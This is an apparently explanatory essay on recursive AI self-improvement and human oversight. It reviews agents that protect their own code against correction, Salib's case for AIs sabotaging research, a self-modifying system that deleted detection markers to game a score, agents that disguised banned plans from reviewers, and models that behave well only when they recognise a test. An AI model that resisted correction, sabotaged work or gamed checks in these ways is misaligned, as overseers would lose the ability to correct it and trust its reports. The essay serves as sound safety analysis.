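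"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal, which may not be what people want. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist its designers if they had specified the goal incorrectly. It might also stop itself from learning better values. For example, a hospital assistant might start out caring only about short waiting times but be designed to change its goal as it learns what else patients want. Caring about privacy later would make waits longer, so the assistant should switch off the learning now if it judges by its present goal.

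The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. A realistic chess player wouldn't change its goal to "return 1", but if its goal depended only on the reported results, it might still hack the program that reports who won.

These results also apply to a knowledge seeker, because Everitt and colleagues allow for goals like Orseau's. A realistic knowledge seeker would still seek knowledge after any number of upgrades, but a hedonistic one could change its goal to "return 1" and never learn anything again. Orseau is right that an agent can't plant new knowledge for itself to find, but it can still change how it scores what it knows.

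### When the world can change the agent's code

In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau consider changes that come from outside the agent. They place the agent's code in the world, where other things can read and rewrite it. On each turn the agent proposes the code it will run next, but the world decides which code runs. The agent can therefore "die", meaning that the world can replace its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal.

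For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 when it has that code and 0 otherwise.

They argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, which lets it write its own observations, would behave exactly like the survival agent. They consider a simple case in which the agent's code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and always makes the box show a reward of 0. While its code is intact, the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 every time. It therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when the survival agent does, so the two agents make the same choices.

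The reward seeker's goal is still reward, but reward has become so easy to get that its only remaining task is to stay intact.

A knowledge seeker can't get unlimited utility from the box. Ring and Orseau explain the difference with a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to be intact to be surprised, since the program that replaces it would see only predictable observations. Even when intact, it still has to find something surprising.

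For example, suppose an agent has 100 steps left. It can spend them in a sealed vault, where its code is safe but it will see nothing new, or outside, where there is a 1% chance at each step that something will permanently replace its code. Until that happens, half of its observations outside will surprise it.

| Agent | Expected utility in the vault | Expected utility outside |
|---|---|---|
| Survival agent | 100 | 63 |
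| Reward seeker with a delusion box | 100 | 63 |
| Surprise seeker | 0 | 31 |

The first two agents stay in the vault, and the surprise seeker leaves. It would still take precautions, and Ring and Orseau write that the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous". It has to stop the world from changing its code, because a changed agent might not choose its actions intelligently.

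Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward seeker depends on the agent already knowing which world it is in and being able to fake its reward while still seeing everything else, including threats. They think the conclusion holds more generally, which is plausible, but they didn't prove it.

Ring and Orseau think the knowledge seeker compares well with the survival agent because it keeps doing its job. It's less clear that people should prefer it. Both agents would treat an engineer who wanted to correct them as a danger to their code. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating. A survival agent might stay in a well-guarded vault, but a knowledge seeker would have to keep leaving to interact with the world, including people.

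### Whether an AI would keep its curiosity

An AI without curiosity could, in principle, add it to itself. Curiosity is useful, and animals probably evolved it because they couldn't tell in advance which facts would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a powerful AI wouldn't need to add curiosity, because it could calculate the value of information instead.

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a complete surprise, such as buried treasure found by someone who pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people's hunches about what is worth investigating also come from experience, mostly that of their ancestors. An AI could study past discoveries and adopt a policy for what to investigate. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, look into discolored ground only when that took little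 effort, and adjust the policy as it saw what worked.

An AI that had done that would gain nothing by learning to enjoy investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adopting curiosity to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. People open car doors because they want to go somewhere. The drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door all day.

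Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI that starts out curious "might well choose" to replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This need not contradict the theorem that realistic agents would keep their goals, because they separate a drive from the part of a mind that approves of it. Suppose an AI spends 30 hours a week on puzzles, but could get everything useful from them in 10 by using a value-of-information calculation. If solving puzzles is part of what the AI ultimately wants, the other 20 hours aren't wasted and it will keep its curiosity. If its final goal is to cure diseases and the puzzles are only a habit left over from training, it will drop the habit and gain 20 hours.

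An agent like Orseau's, with knowledge as its only final goal, would therefore not reason its way out of curiosity, but a trained AI might. Even if xAI trained Grok to feel some pull toward new things, and not just to act curious, Grok would still have to endorse that pull to stay curious once it could edit itself.

If the AI did replace curiosity with calculation, people would lose whatever protection its curiosity had given them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every kind, then stop exploring once it had nothing more to gain and eat the best one over and over until the end of time.

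Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that AI systems will work this way. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about information. They are more confident in a weaker claim, that no AI will end up with specifically human curiosity. Musk's plan might work with another kind of curiosity, as long as the AI kept it.

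### Whether more knowledge would improve its values

Some people hope that an AI's values will improve as it learns. This would be especially convenient with a knowledge-seeking AI, which might come to know more about ethics and human life than anyone.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel debated whether a machine far more intelligent than people could want to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought this goal was "stupid" and that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it if it interacted flexibly with the world and could change its goals in light of experience. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" meant. The goal is stupid by human standards, but a machine that already had it would have no reason to use those standards, and by its own standards, stopping would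 be a mistake.

Goertzel's best argument is that real minds may not work like Omohundro's chess robot. Pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real system would probably run partly on processes that no goal fully controls. Its goals might then drift whether or not it approved. Goertzel admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and complained that the other side had none either. Everitt and colleagues later supplied a proof for ideal agents, but it doesn't address his objection, because he doubts that real systems are like them.

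He also objected that Omohundro's argument relies on evolution, and so applies only when many separate AIs compete for resources. This objection is less convincing, because Omohundro says that competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, whereas an AI that examines itself could look for all of its weaknesses. The chess robot would resist playing checkers even if it had no rivals.

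If goals do drift, they won't necessarily drift toward kindness. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that an AI will fix whatever it considers a flaw. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined is usually just more dangerous. People torn between spite and harmony may choose harmony as they grow wiser, but that is because they already cared about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's inner conflicts to be between much stranger drives, and they expect the AI to settle them using other strange drives.

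This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes a mind kind. It's weaker against a more modest hope about language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people trying to be good. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs lack all of the human machinery of motivation by default, but a model that has picked up some human concern for others might strengthen it on reflection, as people sometimes do. Even then, much would depend on the starting values, because a knowledge seeker could learn everything about kindness and still treat it only as a fact about people.

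### An AI that might refuse to build its successor

If an AI wants to keep its goals, building a more intelligent successor is risky, because the successor might not share them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI are also reasons for an AI to fear it. The paper starts with a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI soon begins to dismantle the computers its creator runs on.

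The paperclip AI could give its successor a copy of its own goal, but if that goal is "maximize the paperclips that I make", the successor will try to maximize its own output and will compete with the original for the same metal. Salib thinks goals like this are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

An AI and its successor might learn different goals even if both trained on the same measure of success. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including the useless ones. In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal, and its successor about casting it. The successor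 might make more paperclips, but it would be a failure by the first AI's standards.

The AI couldn't easily solve this by copying its real goals into a successor, because training spreads them across billions of parameters that neither people nor the AI can interpret. Testing the successor wouldn't reliably show whether it had the same goals either, since a successor with different goals might behave well until it was in charge.

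An AI might instead require a mathematical proof before it changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine" rewrites its code only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. However, an AI usually can't predict every decision of a much better planner, because if it could, it could plan equally well itself. It would have to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. So an AI that relied only on proofs couldn't fully trust a successor that used the same rules of proof. It could trust one with weaker rules, but then each generation would need weaker rules than the one before. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already knows what every change will do.

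Salib expects AI systems to recognize the danger of a misaligned successor first, then become able to build more capable AI, and only later learn how to give it the right goals. Each ability is harder than the last, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If the abilities arrive in this order, an AI that could improve itself would already know that it shouldn't, because it couldn't yet give its successor the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

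The short essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that a misaligned AI could safely improve itself only if it could solve alignment, which its human designers had failed to do. If alignment turned out to be easy, that would help people too.

One reply is that an AI could become much more capable without risking its goals. Commenters on a shorter version that Salib posted online suggested faster processors, more memory, a built-in calculator, and narrow AI systems to use as tools. An AI could also make thousands of copies of itself and delete each one once it finished its task. Salib answers that a very large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, and that large groups, such as corporations, often pursue aims that their members don't share. He grants that some improvements are less risky but doubts that they would be as transformative. His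 doubt is hard to accept, because thousands of copies working day and night could do an enormous amount of research, including on how to align a successor.

Some goals are easy to copy. If an AI cares about the total number of paperclips in the universe, whoever makes them, then a successor with the same goal would help it. A knowledge seeker's goal is harder to copy, even though Orseau wrote it as a short formula, because the formula refers to the agent's own beliefs. A separate successor would want to improve *its* beliefs and might compete with the original for the same telescopes, and its discoveries would be no use to the original unless it shared them. The original would do better to upgrade itself and keep its memories, or to care about what any agent learns.

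Another commenter proposed that an AI make small changes to itself, with frequent checks and backups. Salib replied that once an AI's goals had changed, it wouldn't want to restore the old ones. The original AI could stay in charge and test a changed copy first, but it would face the same problem people face when they test an AI.

An AI also doesn't need a guarantee that a successor will share its goal before it takes the risk of building one. Suppose it expects to make 100 paperclips by itself. A successor would make 1,000 if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. The risk is worth taking if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If people are 90% likely to replace the AI soon, it can expect to make only 10 by itself, and a chance of just over 1% is enough. An AI about to lose to a rival would be in a similar position. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is secure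 and already doing well, which may not describe the first ones able to build a successor.

Companies may improve their AI systems whether or not the systems would choose to improve themselves. Salib accepts this, but suggests that AIs might secretly stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, and producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. The AIs would have an extra motive because companies tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. Salib presents this sabotage as a way that AI might save people from themselves. But people would already have lost control of an AI that sabotaged their research, and it could use the same methods against safety research. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, so they would have to disobey their instructions to bring about the plateau that Salib predicts.

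## How far AI now builds AI, and what that does to oversight

Companies already use their models to help build better ones. This could weaken oversight even if no model ever disobeyed. People might have to check more work than they can manage, or work they can't understand. A system might alter its safeguards while improving itself. And a fault too small to notice could pass from one version to the next.

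### More work than people can check

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This created a backlog in code review, which Anthropic explains by Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose an improvement takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the job takes a day and a half instead of five days, and review grows from a fifth of the time to two thirds. Unless review speeds up too, the job can't get more than five times faster, even if the writing takes no time. So a company in a hurry will be tempted to review less carefully, or to let an AI do it.

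Anthropic already has Claude review proposed code changes before anyone merges them. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That's a gain, since people had missed those bugs. But a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may have the same blind spots, and someone still has to judge how good the reviewer is.

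Automated tests don't solve the problem either. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the projects' tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, there had been less agent work than human work. A researcher can't closely watch that much agent work and also do a day's work.

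### Work that people can't follow

Review can fail even when reviewers have plenty of time. An AI might propose a new training method that works for reasons none of its reviewers understand, and they would have to either reject a real improvement or trust a method they can't explain. There is no well-documented case of a company adopting such a method from an AI. The closest example in Anthropic's account is an employee's description of days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", though people in many other jobs could say the same.

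There is better evidence about one of the main ways people follow what a model is doing, which is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the model doesn't tailor its reasoning to the reader. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI hid the reasoning of an early model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, more than on what the models can do.

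METR found that this tool is fairly easy to damage. It gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, their average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low enough for the reasoning to be useful to a monitor. But the training set was small and ordinary, and an AI that designed a training run for some other purpose could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

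### Safeguards that the system can edit

The best-known system that rewrites its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), introduced in 2025. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change is beneficial before making it, but the DGM keeps a change if the new version does well enough on programming problems.

Its developers noticed that the output of some variants reported tests that had never been run. They asked the system to fix this, and scored it using special markers in the agent's output that helped them detect false reports. One variant got a high score by removing the markers. The developers caught this because they kept a traceable record of every change.

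This small experiment ran in a sealed environment and harmed nobody, but it shows how optimizing for a score can undermine a safeguard. Deleting the markers raised the variant's score, so it didn't have to be hostile to its developers to do it.

A system might also be able to edit the record of its changes, which is itself a safeguard. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a system that can revise its procedures for auditing or undoing changes may undermine oversight of every later change. They also warn that if a system can revise the criteria it has to meet, a higher score may mean only that the test has become easier.

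So far, few researchers have built systems like that. Almost all the systems Chen and colleagues survey improve against a fixed outside standard and can't rewrite their own definition of "better". They also found that the most successful self-improvement relies on the strictest checks, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof, and that systems that only grade themselves do worst. This gives developers a selfish reason to keep the standard where the system can't change it. That incentive helps less where no strict check exists, such as when an AI has to judge whether its successor is honest.

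### Faults that successors inherit

A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a program that skips the certificate check may connect to an impostor. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that used certificates to plant a fault in a hyperagent, a system that can rewrite both the agent that does the work and the procedure for improving it. Researchers gave the hyperagent practice tasks involving sites that had issued their own certificates, which a careful program would refuse. The part of the system that writes improvements then added a standing instruction to skip the check.

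Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary, clean tasks. They kept doing so even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. This is probably because skipping the check didn't lower their scores on those tasks, so the process didn't favor versions that had dropped the instruction.

In that experiment the fault was passed on, but it didn't grow. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as they build their successors, until people lose control of them. No one has publicly demonstrated this in any company's main models.

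Researchers have measured milder forms of drift over repeated updates. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the score a system used to accept its own changes rose while its correctness, by an outside measure, fell. Another system collected so many skills that it got worse at finding the right one and did worse on its tasks. Even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety behavior. Chen and colleagues report a study in which nine language models revised their own translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency much more than accuracy and pulled the text toward each model's own habits.

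Drift like this is easy to miss if people compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a company accepts any update that makes the model at most 1% less likely to refuse a dangerous request than the previous version. After 50 accepted updates, the model could refuse only about 60% as often as it did at the start (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Comparing each version with the original would avoid this mistake, but people would have to know in advance which behaviors to compare.

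According to Pu and colleagues, studies of systems that improve their own method of improvement mostly measure whether the systems became more capable. Fewer also measure whether the systems still obeyed their constraints and whether people could still intervene.

### What the companies have measured

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's best-known figure, and it covers only the lines that the company can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure how much code Claude writes, not how much of the research AI does, so they would be 100% if Claude did all the typing and people made every decision.

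Anthropic runs a test that comes closer to research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Anthropic cautions that real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly this much.

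How well AI chooses the next step in research is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

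The most ambitious measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured only how fast scores rose on tasks with clear answers.

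The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

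It is even harder to tell how much of this AI caused. METR is confident that the acceleration doesn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the researchers involved and credited the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview to human research. People may therefore have started the acceleration, with AI adding to it later.

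OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September one, counts finished tasks instead. It estimates that agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents failed three quarters of the time at complicated code for running trained models. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing them.

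Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because a lab might then need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate.

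### The case that the loop will outrun people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in what researchers can do. Her argument has three steps.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training method uses that power. If better methods used to account for 60% of progress and extra computing power for 40%, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

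Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost in labor has to keep growing to hold the new speed. Cotra's rough total is ten times the labor, as if every researcher could do ten days of work in one. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelve times. Their estimate only weakly supports the calculation, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

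The danger comes from what might happen next. If better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers build better AI, the time between generations could shrink, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Whether it does depends on how quickly the work gets harder. In this invented example, the first generation takes a year to build and each one doubles the speed of research:

| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
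|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

If people need three months to check each generation properly, they can keep up forever in the second and third rows. In the first row, the sixth generation would take only 2.8 months to build, so it would be ready while people were still checking the fifth. Not long afterward, they would be several generations behind and relying on the AI's own account of what it had built.

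Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the extrapolation is naive but takes it very seriously. He expects such a fast transition to go badly, and probably to kill everyone, unless somebody stops it or the estimates are wrong.

The best evidence on this side is that informed people have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be almost fully automated in about 2032, whereas Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data in which this plausibly happens by the end of 2027. Outsiders may also see an acceleration late, because companies use their best models internally before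 they release them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to see only a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the trend, although someone looking only at the public models could read them that way. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year.

This makes a fast loop a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish which row of the table is right, because a one-time boost from AI could temporarily double the rate of progress in any of them. The problems might get harder afterward.

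### The case that it will stay slow enough to steer

AI isn't the only thing Anthropic has been adding to its research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. This is separate from the computing power for training, which METR had ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

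research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Suppose AI quadruples the useful labor and the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments. The labor alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, the computing power alone 1.9 times, and the two together 4 times. Someone who overlooked the computing power would credit AI with nearly double its real contribution. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the added computing power is included.

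The purchase does seem to belong to the loop, since AI caused it by making experiments more worth running. But a company can't copy chips and power stations the way it copies software. If progress needs proportionally more of them, the loop can go only as fast as people can build them, and a data center is much easier to see than an idea. OpenAI likewise expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

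People also still set most of the direction. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Chen and colleagues give a reason to think this won't change quickly. Systems improve themselves well when something can check the answer, but choosing a research direction means deciding which questions are worth answering, and no checker exists for that. They also cite evidence of "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of how to do research.

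The measured acceleration may be confined to work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures, starting around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but most of the usable tests are in programming and mathematics. So far, the systems have not become unmanageable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thinks they may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

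Anthropic doubts that the need for human judgment will slow AI development for long. It argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is what Claude does best. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before.

That would be good for productivity but would have mixed effects on control. A researcher who directs 50 projects makes the decisions in all of them but knows much less about each. So human direction could still limit speed while becoming a weaker form of oversight. A slow loop isn't necessarily safe either, since the instruction to skip certificate checks survived in a small experiment with no time pressure.

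AI has very probably sped up Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, but by how much is far less certain. There is little evidence of a loop in which each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last. This is limited reassurance about human control, though, because reviewers are already struggling with a speed-up of only about twofold.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

The most useful experiment would hold computing power fixed. A company could give similar teams the same research problem and the same computing budget, with one team using its newest AI and another using last year's. If the newest AI gives a bigger advantage each time the company repeats the comparison, labor is the main constraint and AI's improvement of AI could keep accelerating. If the advantage levels off, computing power is the constraint. Some of the problems should have answers that are hard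 to check, because a slowdown is most likely there.

The 20% result from Anthropic's test on researchers' good decisions is the main figure to track for human direction. If models started to beat good human choices half the time, the argument that people will remain the bottleneck would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if people intervened less often on long tasks, as long as they were still checking closely enough to notice when they should intervene.

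Speed alone won't show whether people are in control. Companies could also plant harmless faults in AI-written changes and measure how many the reviewers catch and how quickly. They could compare how long people need to check a new model with how long the next one takes to build. In the Hugging Face break-in, weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and OpenAI's alarm, which would be a very long delay in the case described in the table's first row.

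To address drift, Pu and colleagues propose starting two copies of a system from the same point. One keeps its old method of improving itself, and the other uses a revised method on the same budget. The copies are then compared on an outside test that neither can change. This would separate the effects of the new method from those of extra time and money. If the test covered honesty and obedience as well as skill, it could also catch a method that made the system more capable but less controllable.

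These tests may get harder to run as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In another METR study, recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this might pass every test for drift by behaving well only when it recognizes that it is being tested.

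Outsiders also face the problem that the companies own the best data. METR saw much of Anthropic's, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed material included the reasons for the 80% estimate.

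## Proposals for keeping self-improving AI under human control

If people can't check AI-built AI fast enough, they could use AI to help check it, limit what AI may change without their approval, or slow development. Each idea has serious supporters, and a company could use all three.

### Letting AI do the safety research

Alignment research is work on giving AI systems the goals and behavior that people intend. If AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable, it might speed up alignment research too. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, argues that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that its methods can help make AI development safer. Clune has a stake in this as a researcher at Recursive, a company trying to build self-improving AI.

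The early results are encouraging. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

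In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including flattery, lying under pressure, and making claims that a source doesn't support. A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one. An agent read earlier research, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of the model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

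On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scores zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring a test.

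The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, and the agents beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more telling result is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

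If each model had to align a more capable successor, a weaker model would have to improve a stronger one. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the audit covered only the same ten failures, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

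The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low number is weak evidence about agents that do try hard.

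### Who judges the research

Tests already existed for all ten of those failures. Much of safety research has no such tests, and somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge research proposals. Safety researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers confidently scored at least two points apart. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

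With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does suggest that models can improve greatly at other work without getting better at this task. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The test also treats the researchers' opinions as correct, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right.

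*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in more than 90,000 proposals by six models. Experts compared AI proposals with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a busy reviewer could easily approve research that looks better than it is.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence that the next one isn't "scheming", meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People combine the evidence into a risk estimate and decide whether to deploy the new model. As the agents improve, people hand more of the work to them.

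Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

People could also reach the wrong conclusion from correct papers. Suppose they start out thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Agents produce ten papers, each with a result that would be half as likely if the model were scheming as if it were not. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is a one in ten chance that the assumption is wrong, and a wrong assumption would make the results worthless, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Another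 hundred papers based on that assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents that run on the same model share much more. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose the mistakes that shared assumptions cause. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment can rely on later experiments, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI.

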